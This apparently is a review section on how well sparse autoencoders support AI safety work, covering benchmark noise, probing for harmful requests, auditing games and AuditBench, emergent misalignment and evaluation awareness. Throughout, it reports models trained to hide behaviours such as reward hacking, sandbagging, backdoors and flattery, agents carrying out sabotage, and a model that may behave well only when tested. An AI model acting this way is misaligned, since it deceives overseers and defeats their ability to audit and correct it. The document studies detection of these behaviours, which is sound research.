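No single restricted version matched the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did poorly on editing. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 on labels and 0.73 on editing but did worse than the frozen decoder on probing. The gaps in probing also look larger when measured from 0.5, the score for guessing. With five features, the soft-frozen decoder has 64% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

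The restricted versions are also less random than their names suggest. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is perpendicular to r. Training can set u freely, and u accounts for 36% of the direction's squared length. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random starting point is almost perpendicular to any given concept, so a soft-frozen feature can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that concept. These SAEs have 73,728 features, and the closest of that many purely random directions would reach only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept has practically no chance of lying within any feature's permitted range, which rules out an exact match but still allows a substantial partial one.

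They also tried tighter limits, which partly answers this objection. At a minimum cosine of 0.95, training controls only about 10% of the squared length, but the RAVEL average was still 0.681 and the probing score was 0.637. With completely frozen directions drawn uniformly at random, the RAVEL average fell to 0.562. So a little learning in the decoder seems to be enough for a good editing score. Part of that score may come from the test itself, since SAEBench uses 7,000 examples to learn which features to swap.

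Freezing the decoder has another weakness as a baseline for labels and probing, because those scores depend only on when features fire, which the encoder determines. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that every feature kept its firing rule but got another feature's direction. The label score stayed at 0.790, and the five-feature probing score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857. An SAE with a frozen decoder and a trained encoder can therefore do well on both scores by learning good firing rules.

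The frozen encoder is a better test of labels, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its features had label scores above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Still, a random firing rule produced a clear label surprisingly often, including one for words for kindness and other good qualities in people.

The editing comparison is not very informative at the other two places the team tested. The trained BatchTopK SAEs averaged 0.512 on RAVEL at layer 19 of Gemma and 0.533 on Llama-3-8B, while a swap that changes nothing averages 0.5. The trained SAEs therefore had almost no advantage for the restricted versions to match. Across all the models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three seeds per comparison, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two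 SAEs are equally good.

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, argued that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The current version concludes that the standard scores are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and describes the findings as a critique of evaluation rather than a verdict on SAEs. The evidence supports the later conclusion much better. It shows that a restricted SAE can score well without fully trained features, but not that the features of a fully trained SAE are wrong.

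### Data with known features

To check whether an SAE has found the right features, researchers need data whose true features they already know. In the synthetic experiment from the first section, Korznikov and colleagues made all the true directions equally common. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none.

In a more realistic version, some true features were active in about 6% of the samples and others in only about 3 per million. A feature counted as recovered if some direction in the dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Explained variance did not distinguish the four designs, since all of them explained about 71%, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered only 7–9%.

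The SAEs mainly recovered the most common features, which explains how they could miss so many and still reconstruct fairly well. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity at these frequencies. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle also predicts that SAEs recover common features first, but it concerns dictionaries that are too small. Here the dictionary had room for every true feature, and the SAEs still missed the rare ones.

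This test may be harder for a sparse autoencoder than a real model would be, because with 3,200 random directions in only 100 dimensions, each direction typically has a neighbour at a cosine similarity of about 0.4. It is easier in another way, because its features are active independently, whereas concepts in real text tend to occur together.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger and more structured dataset to replace the small ones that most papers design for themselves. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, and each feature's similarity to its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Some features are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds of the features form trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent is active at a time. For example, "dog" and "bird"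 could be children of "animal". On average, 34 features are active at once. The standard test uses SAEs with only 4,096 features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than there are true ones.

With this dataset, researchers can measure how well the dictionary's directions match the true ones, using the one-to-one pairing described in the section on training runs. They can also measure whether each feature fires when its matching true feature is active, which they summarise with the F1 score, a combination of precision and recall. They can't make either measurement in a language model.

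None of the five designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested was perfect. Matryoshka SAEs best matched the true features' directions and firing despite relatively poor reconstruction, a pattern similar to their results on SAEBench. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose one feature at a time and subtract its contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed well by using accidental overlaps between directions, without learning the true features. A more powerful encoder can therefore improve reconstruction without improving the features.

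The ranking of designs is unsettled even on this dataset. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on it, TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst, but the two teams used different settings and measures of recovery. The family trees may also favour Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested groups suit data in which general concepts contain specific ones.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. Every activation in it is a sum of fixed directions, so the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction. SAEs are designed for these conditions, so one that fails the test has little chance with a real model, where the conditions may not hold. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a real model may also contain curved concepts or other structures that the dataset leaves out. For example, TopK SAEs did very well on the synthetic data of Korznikov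 and colleagues, but on Gemma the difference between their scores and those of partly frozen versions was no clearer than it was for other designs.

### How noisy are the scores?

Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, then used these tools to audit six of its scores. He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 65,000 features, changing only the random seed. Any variation in the scores therefore had to come from the test itself, for example from which texts or features it sampled.

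If a test's scores have a standard deviation of s across runs, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of s√2. Chanin estimated s from only five runs, so if two SAEs are each tested once, their scores must differ by 2.78 × s√2, or about 3.93s, to show a difference between the SAEs at the 95% level. The last column of the table gives this threshold.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
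|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL average | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Labels | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Original probing test, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 500 features removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL cause score | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
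| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

The 113-dataset probing test, a later addition to SAEBench, gives much steadier scores than the original. On the original test with one feature, scores must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 that Korznikov and colleagues reported. Trained and frozen SAEs may therefore score so closely partly because the test can't detect small differences. TPP with 10 features removed is even worse, since its mean score was only 0.025 and the smallest reliable difference would be about 0.04.

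Running each test several times helps, though less than the audit suggests. The audit gives a threshold of roughly 1.6s for averages of three runs, but its own formula gives about 2.3s.

The RAVEL average varies much less than the two scores it combines. The cause and isolation scores had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If they varied independently, the standard deviation of their average would be about 0.013, but it was 0.001. The two scores must move in opposite directions, presumably because swapping more features changes the other answers as well as the intended one. So reading the scores separately, as the previous section recommended, requires several runs.

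A score can also be steady on one SAE but fail to distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed in a single setting, each from three seeds, and examined 34 scores. Only seven differed between the variants by more than chance would usually produce. These were four basic measures such as explained variance, the larger probing test with k = 1 and k = 5, and the RAVEL average. Even for the RAVEL average, three quarters of the variation came from the training seed or from when during training he ran the test.

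For nine scores, including SCR and TPP with 10 features removed, each seed produced a different winner, which is about as many scores as one would expect if the winners were random. If a paper trained each variant once and reported the best, that variant could easily have won because of its seed. When Chanin compared SAEs that differed a lot, the scores ranked them much more similarly, with an average correlation of 0.44 instead of 0.08.

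### Scores that fall as training continues

In another check, Chanin tracked four quite different SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. Most scores rose, but TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more features removed. With 10 features removed, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Taken at face value, the falling scores imply that researchers should stop training early.

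This evidence isn't conclusive, because more training could in principle make an SAE worse at separating concepts. Splitting and absorption both spread a concept over several features, so a test that removes a fixed number of features would remove less of the concept. Researchers need to know the true features to tell whether the score is misleading or the SAE is worse.

Chanin therefore trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and built versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR for it. He measured how well each score's ranking of the SAEs agreed with their true quality. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means none and −1 means the ranking is reversed.

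| Score | Agreement with correct directions | Agreement with correct firing |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for single true features, k = 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Probing for single true features, k = 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing for combinations of true features, k = 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, 10 features removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 features removed | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | +0.65 | +0.41 |
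| SCR, 500 features removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

SCR with 10 features removed does fairly well here, but Chanin also tested an artificial SAE that had the correct directions and firing for 4,096 true features. It scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, possibly because the test always removes the same number of features. If a perfect dictionary represents the unwanted concept with one or two features, the other eight or nine removed must represent something else, perhaps something the probe needs. This would also explain why SCR gets worse as the number removed rises to 500, about an eighth of the dictionary.

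On three variants of the synthetic data, SCR's agreement with the correct directions ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Each figure comes from only five SAEs, so some of the spread must be chance. TPP with 10 features removed was unrelated to the correct directions. It agreed better with SAE quality when the test used rare true features that the SAE had no room for, so it is unclear what the score measures. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both SCR and TPP, and his evidence justifies this, at least for the settings in common use.

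Sparse probing did best, but it can't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones when scores are already near the maximum. With 16 features, its accuracy on single true features was above 99% for almost every SAE, even though the average match between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin counted a score as successful if it agreed with either of the two measures of quality. Correct firing matters more for safety monitoring, because a monitor depends on a feature being active when its concept is present. None of the scores reliably measured correct firing. In sparse probing, the probe can learn its own threshold for each feature, so a feature that also fires weakly on many irrelevant texts still scores well. Someone who only checks whether the feature is active would get a false alarm on each of those texts.

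Chanin still recommends reporting label scores and the RAVEL average. Neither could be included in this comparison, because labels need real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so it is unknown how well either score agrees with the true features. Label scores vary little between runs, but the experiments on random networks show that a consistent score can still measure the wrong thing.

The scores detect a badly broken SAE. When Chanin gave an SAE random weights and adjusted it to have the usual number of active features, it did worse than the trained SAE on all six tests. But it still scored 0.744 on five-feature probing, compared with 0.858 for the trained SAE, and its labels scored 0.694, compared with 0.790. The random SAE's scores are much better reference points than 0.5 for judging whether a score is high.

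### What a study should report

A study that presents an SAE's scores as evidence for its features should now include several checks:

- It should train each SAE from at least three seeds, run each test more than once, and compare the differences with the test's own noise.
- It should give the scores of an SAE trained on a random network and of partly frozen SAEs, with the same data and settings. Korznikov and colleagues advise reading the gap separately for each score instead of declaring an overall pass or fail.
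- It should show how many known features the SAE design recovers from synthetic data, and whether they fire at the right times.
- It should use the larger probing test, leave out TPP and SCR, and cover a range of sparsity levels. The SAEBench team suggests 20 to 200 active features, because many scores change with sparsity alone.
- It should say how many features respond to only one or two words, since label scores don't reveal this.

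An SAE that does well on all of these may still have a poor feature for the concept that a safety claim depends on. SAEBench averages over ordinary concepts for which labelled examples are easy to find, and deception isn't one of them. A study that relies on a deception feature should therefore run the same controls on that feature. It should find the best deception detector in a partly frozen SAE and in an SAE from a random network, then test both alongside the original feature on new transcripts.

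Testing on new transcripts is essential because dictionaries are so large. Suppose a researcher has 16 transcripts, 8 of them deceptive, and looks for a feature that fires on exactly those 8. A feature that had a one-half chance of firing on each transcript, regardless of its content, would match this pattern with a probability of 1 in 65,536. A dictionary of 73,728 such features would contain, on average, about one that matched by chance.

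## Do features help with safety tasks more than simpler methods?

Summary scores are a substitute for directly testing whether a sparse autoencoder helps researchers do a task better than simpler tools do. The direct test doesn't require knowing a model's true features. Safety researchers have mostly tried it on two kinds of task: detecting a problem they can already describe, such as a harmful request, and auditing a model for a problem that nobody has described to them.

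### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment on detecting prompts in which a user seeks help with something harmful, a task where they had expected SAEs to have an advantage. They trained probes on activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts from a collection of harmful requests and a collection of ordinary instructions. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources.

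Both sets contained cases meant to mislead a probe. To some of the harmful prompts, the team added jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. It turned other prompts into harmless ones that still looked harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. The unfamiliar test prompts used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, so a probe that had only learned to recognise the tricks in the training data would do badly on them.

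An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activation, including those that differ between the two training collections for irrelevant reasons. The team reasoned that a probe restricted to a few SAE features would be more likely to rely on the relevant concepts and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

The opposite happened. The team scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (guessing gives 0.5). The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature properly separated even the training prompts. Probes using about 20 features did, but they performed clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

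Using few features was only part of the problem. When the team trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's whole reconstruction, these also did worse than probes on the activation itself:

| Prompts | Probe on the activation | Drop with the Gemma Scope reconstruction | Drop with the fine-tuned SAE's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.0 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| New, from the same sources | 1.0 | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
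| Unfamiliar | 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, a probe on the Gemma Scope reconstruction does almost as well as a probe on the original activation. On unfamiliar prompts, the probe on the reconstruction misranks about one pair in twenty, while the probe on the activation misranks about one in a thousand. A researcher who tested only on familiar prompts would have concluded that the SAE kept everything relevant.

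Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons for the failure, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help a sparse probe. The SAE may have missed or distorted the concepts involved. Or it may represent the accidental differences between the collections as neatly as the real difference, so that making the probe sparse would not favor the real one.

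The comparison also slightly understates the SAE's contribution. In an early version of the two collections, one of the best features for separating them fired on question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before training any probes, so the ordinary probe benefited from what the SAE had revealed.

The team stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs, citing this result and similar ones from other groups. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team later moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering altogether.

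### A hundred and thirteen more datasets

A poor result on one task could just mean that SAEs are badly suited to that task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 113 tasks, from predicting whether a headline ran on the front page to judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope, and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

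They imitated a practitioner choosing a tool. For each dataset, they trained five standard kinds of classifier on the activations, picked the one that did best on validation data, and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the candidates. If SAE probes are useful, the second score should be higher on average. This procedure avoids the easy mistake of training many SAE probes and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test data.

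With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The team had partly expected this, since an ordinary classifier needs little help when it has enough examples. They then made the task harder by using as few as two training examples or by reducing one class to 5% of the data, but the average still did not improve. SAE probes also did no better than logistic regression, the standard linear probe, when the team randomly flipped up to half the labels.

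SAE probes also generalized worse to test data that differed from the training data. In one dataset, the task is to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the team translated the sentences into French, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", doesn't indicate this limit, so this is another case of the poor recall described in the section on labels.

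In 2024, an Anthropic team led by Bricken reported that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. That team used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only its strength at the last token. When Kantamneni's team switched to the highest strength, the share of datasets on which SAE probes performed better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

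But the switch had let the SAE probes use the whole text, while the competing methods still used one token. The team then built an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to weight most, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Anthropic had tried to make its comparison fair by also taking the highest value of each number in the activation across the text. This works poorly, probably because a single number in an activation rarely corresponds to anything specific. The biology data may also have belonged to the minority of datasets on which SAE probes win.

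Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, the paper's two lead authors, had wanted SAEs to outperform the alternatives. In a post about the paper, they write that SAE results repeatedly looked promising, but the advantage disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

One finding that partly held up concerns CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. About a quarter of its labels appear to be wrong, judging by a majority vote of three language models. On those sentences, a single SAE feature gave the right answer considerably more often than logistic regression. This makes sense, because the SAE learned the feature without the faulty labels. But the two methods were about equally accurate over the whole dataset, so the feature must have done worse where the labels were correct.

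### What a lost contest can show

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that these comparisons do not test what people had claimed for SAEs. In his view, they test whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a small number of sensible concepts. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable features and left nothing out, a probe restricted to a few of those features might still generalise no better than an ordinary one.

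Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that the size of the gap still matters, and that he would have been content if SAE probes had come close. A large gap suggests to him that the SAE failed to find the right concepts, either because the model has no concept of harmful intent or because the SAE is poor. He also stressed that he had changed his mind because of many results together, including absorption, missing features and how few convincing successes there were.

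Both points seem right, but they address different questions. The probe on the full reconstruction supports Nanda more than the sparse probes do, because it doesn't depend on the assumption that Marks disputes. It can use every feature and still did worse, which shows that the SAE dropped something relevant to harmful intent, but not that the features it kept are wrong.

An SAE computes its features from the activation, so anything a classifier can learn from the features it could in principle learn from the activation. With unlimited data and no restriction on the kind of classifier, features can at best match activations. They can do better only when training data are scarce or the test data differ from the training data, by making the classifier more likely to learn the right pattern. This benefit has to outweigh the unavoidable loss of information in the SAE's reconstruction.

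Researchers can measure how much of a linear probe's signal an SAE captures. The probe's score is a dot product w · x, and the activation x is the SAE's reconstruction x̂ plus an error e, so the score is exactly the sum of w · x̂ and w · e. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies this split to a published deception probe on Qwen3-8B and finds that only 26% of the probe's signal lay in the reconstruction, with 74% in the error. Removing the SAE features that best matched the probe changed about a third of its classifications when it was applied to the reconstruction, but almost none when it was applied to the real activation. An explanation of this probe through SAE features would therefore cover only about a quarter of its signal, though this is a single probe that the paper presents as a boundary case.

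The comparisons also remove one advantage of SAEs, which need no labelled examples, by giving both methods the same labels. A commenter on the DeepMind post added that a model's own concept might differ subtly from the benchmark's. A feature for something that overlaps 98% with harmful intent would score worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's definition, yet might predict the model's behaviour better. The commenter suggested testing whether features predict what the model will do, such as refuse a request. For a monitor that has to enforce a human definition of harm, though, the benchmark's concept is the relevant one.

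### The competition has improved

Trained probes have become stronger since these experiments. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes to detect falsehoods on up to 152,980 examples and applied them to AI agents carrying out sabotage. At a threshold where 1% of innocent steps raised an alarm, the best probe on each agent caught more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. The probe's lead was 25 to 28 percentage points on the largest Qwen model tested.

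But probes have faults too. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) found that published deception probes often flagged honest texts that share surface features with deceptive ones, such as sarcasm or recited false statements. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general deception probe improved AUROC by only 0.032 over their baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. They advise developers to decide which kinds of deception they are worried about and train a probe for each.

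That advice works only for kinds of deception that somebody has thought of. A model may also have problems that nobody has anticipated, and an audit is meant to find them.

### Auditing for hidden behaviour

In 2025, Marks and other researchers at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which teams tried to find a hidden objective that the researchers had trained into a model. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training in ways the designers didn't intend. Three of the four teams found it.

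SAEs at first looked like the best tool for finding revealing passages in the model's training data. Marks later reported that semantic search, which simply finds texts similar in meaning to a query, was a good alternative. He concluded that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than he had thought. The game therefore shows that SAEs can help an audit, but it is weaker evidence that an audit needs them. An outside auditor may also have no access to the training data, and so be unable to search them with either method.

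*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes another game, in which auditors looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests. The auditors did not use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, the researchers looked at SAE features for one of the sandbagging models. A feature labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was more active on evaluations than in ordinary chat, and the difference was larger than in the same model with its sandbagging switched off. Auditors might have read this as a sign of sandbagging, but they might equally have read it as the model hedging on hard questions, and they would not have had the switched-off version for comparison. The researchers remain divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

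### AuditBench

Human teams can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so each game yields only one result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent that can repeat an audit as often as needed. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. For example, one version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic.

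The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the target model, and in each condition it gets one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counts as a success if any is right. The team ran the agent 16 times for each pairing of model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool has a second language model write many varied openings for a text, lets the target model continue them outside the usual chat format, and shows the agent the results. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. All three are black-box tools, meaning they use only the target model's inputs and outputs. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of target model.

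The SAE tool listed only the features that fired on 50 fixed, general prompts, so it could have missed behaviours that appear only in particular situations. The agent couldn't choose its own prompts to follow up a suspicion. The SAE was also trained on the original Llama model, before the team added the hidden behaviours, so it may lack features for anything the extra training introduced. An SAE tool without these limits might have helped more. But the other tools that read activations had similar limits, and some of them still helped with the easier targets.

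The SAE clearly helped with one target model, which expresses scepticism about regulating AI only when discussing specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, which listed features for AI governance and for criticism of government. Those features led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with two of the black-box tools. The team chose this example because the SAE had helped, and seven extra successes in 16 runs on one of 56 models add less than one percentage point to the overall average.

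### From evidence to a correct guess

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the tools' output directly to a language model and asked whether it pointed towards the hidden behaviour. Tools that produced good evidence on this test often failed to make the agent more successful in a full investigation.

This is partly because agents often don't use their tools. When the agent had the text-completion technique but no second model to write the openings, it didn't try the technique in two thirds of runs, and it succeeded no more often than with chat alone.

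Tools can also distract the agent. One tool steered the target model towards honesty, but the steered model often reported faults it didn't have. The agent pursued these false leads and succeeded in only 22.3% of runs, far fewer than with no extra tool.

The main obstacle for SAEs is that recognising evidence is much easier than knowing what it is evidence of. One target model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE output included a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Someone who knows about the cheating can see the connection at once, but the agent investigating the model missed it and asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this kind of cheating.

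Published examples of SAE features often depend on the same hindsight. Readers learn about the behaviour and the feature together, so the feature looks like a discovery. An auditor sees it among hundreds of others, most of them irrelevant. It is unclear how much of this difficulty comes from the agent's limitations. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve, but a more capable agent would also get more out of the black-box tools.

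### Neurons as ready-made features

The sandbagging auditors decided that training an SAE would take more resources than they had. If neurons are as readable as some researchers now argue, auditors could skip this step. Shone and Dunlap tested this in November 2026. They had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons for a concept, based on the texts that activate each neuron and the words it promotes. Neither method needs labelled examples or training.

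The chosen neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but they steered models about as well as trained methods did. To audit fine-tuned models, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. This helped an auditor find deliberately implanted behaviours, including backdoors (behaviours that a particular trigger sets off). Someone making the same comparison with an SAE has to consider whether one dictionary fits both models. Neurons avoid this problem because they keep their positions when a model is fine-tuned, although comparing them requires access to the original model.

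Other recent results are mixed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders, a relative of SAEs that imitates a block of neurons. In late layers, a substantial share of the active features were close copies of single neurons, and only these copies corresponded reliably to something in the original network. Keeping the most important neurons also gave a more faithful replacement for the model than a transcoder did. But the transcoders were better at recovering fine-grained concepts, which an auditor reading a list of features needs.

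*SAE-Audit* (2026) favours SAEs more clearly. It uses a language model to predict the outcomes of clinical trials and compares how well different units explain the predictions. One language model labelled each unit, and another used the labels in a detection test. SAE features passed 46% of the time, neurons 25% and random directions 20%. On a harder version, the figures were 25%, 7% and 4%. The paper counts only 4,096 neurons, which is the width of the residual stream in models such as Llama-3.1-8B. These may therefore be individual values in the residual stream rather than the MLP neurons that Shone and Dunlap studied.

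### Hypotheses nobody thought to test

Many researchers who have given up on SAEs as detectors still recommend them for exploration. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues for this by distinguishing tasks that start from a known concept, such as probing and steering, from exploration, where researchers hope to find new concepts. SAEs have done worse than simpler methods on tasks that start from a known concept.

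The best-documented discoveries are modest. One concerned question marks in DeepMind's data. In another, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, although it fires mainly on punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. Any classifier trained on the data could use this difference without learning anything about AI writing.

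Simpler methods could have found this too. When the researchers ran their logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they ran this check after they had used the SAE to find the problem, and they might not have found it with the probe alone. A probe also gives only one direction, which combines everything that helps with the task. Kantamneni and Engels think the probe check would have missed the accidental clue if it had been only the second or third most useful one, whereas an SAE lists each clue separately. They also found the SAE much more convenient, because public websites already have labelled features to browse.

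An SAE doesn't need to be as reliable for exploration as for monitoring. If a feature suggests that a model dislikes AI regulation, the auditor can ask the model about regulation, and the answers are evidence whether or not the feature's label was right. Unstable features and bad labels then waste the auditor's time but don't corrupt the conclusion. That wasted time still matters, as it did with the honesty-steering tool. None of this makes it reassuring to find no suspicious features.

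Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovery. He sees more value in cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect data that isolate it. For example, a model that says what it believes and a model that says what its user believes will give the same answers whenever the user is right. If the user is the only source of labels, researchers can't use a labelled dataset to distinguish the two models, but they might be able to use labelled features.

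Marks's own demonstration used a classifier that had learned gender along with profession, in a set-up like the SCR test. Researchers removed the features whose labels concerned gender, without needing examples that broke the correlation between gender and profession. It later turned out that deleting gendered words from the text also works well. Marks accepts that this makes the demonstration less impressive, though deleting words would not help with a model that flatters its user's beliefs. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise often in practice, since developers could put the same effort into creating the missing examples.

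SAEs also have newer alternatives for exploration. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. An auditor can then read sentences instead of a list of features. Agents with this tool did better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, even without access to its training data. But the descriptions can contain false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of these claims, and also found that longer training can make the descriptions less useful for some kinds of audit.

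Black-box tools' lead in AuditBench may not last. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. This would make activation-reading tools in general more valuable, not SAEs in particular. The strongest evidence for SAEs would be an audit in which they help investigators find a real problem that investigators with other tools miss in the same amount of time. In AuditBench's clearest case of one tool succeeding where the others failed, the successful tool was a black-box one that had the model write its users' messages. It exposed the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers in 29 of 32 runs, because the users the model invented kept saying that they worked at Anthropic. None of the tools that read activations helped the agent discover this model.

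## How do AI developers use features as safety evidence?

In AuditBench, the researchers knew what they had hidden in each model. Developers preparing a commercial model for release can't check their findings against a known answer. Some have used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to work out why a model misbehaved, or whether its good behaviour in tests was genuine.

### OpenAI's persona features

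OpenAI's June 2025 paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used an SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers about unrelated subjects. The SAE had been trained on GPT-4o's activations before any of this fine-tuning. The researchers ran the same test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose average strength had risen most. They then steered the model with each feature to see which changed how often it gave misaligned answers.

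The team named the most influential feature "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made such answers rarer. Its activity also separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. When the team mixed good and bad training examples, the feature sometimes became more active with only 5% bad examples, before the behavioural test detected any misalignment. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples was enough to reverse the misalignment.

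Few feature-based explanations have this much support. The subtraction test starts with models that already misbehave, so it is stronger evidence than the blackmail experiment described earlier, where researchers only strengthened a feature. Reconstruction error also matters less than usual, because steering leaves in place the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

The label is less certain, because the steering results would have been the same if the direction represented villainous dialogue or contempt towards the reader. The team also chose the feature because it affected this kind of misalignment, so a model misaligned in some other way might not activate it. Anyone using the feature as an early warning would also need to know how often its activation rises after harmless fine-tuning, for example on crime novels.

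### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 know it was in a test?

Anthropic publishes a report, called a system card, with each new Claude model. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card, published in September 2025, it used interpretability to examine evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had also become much better at recognising tests, so it might have been aligned, or it might have behaved well only when it suspected a test.

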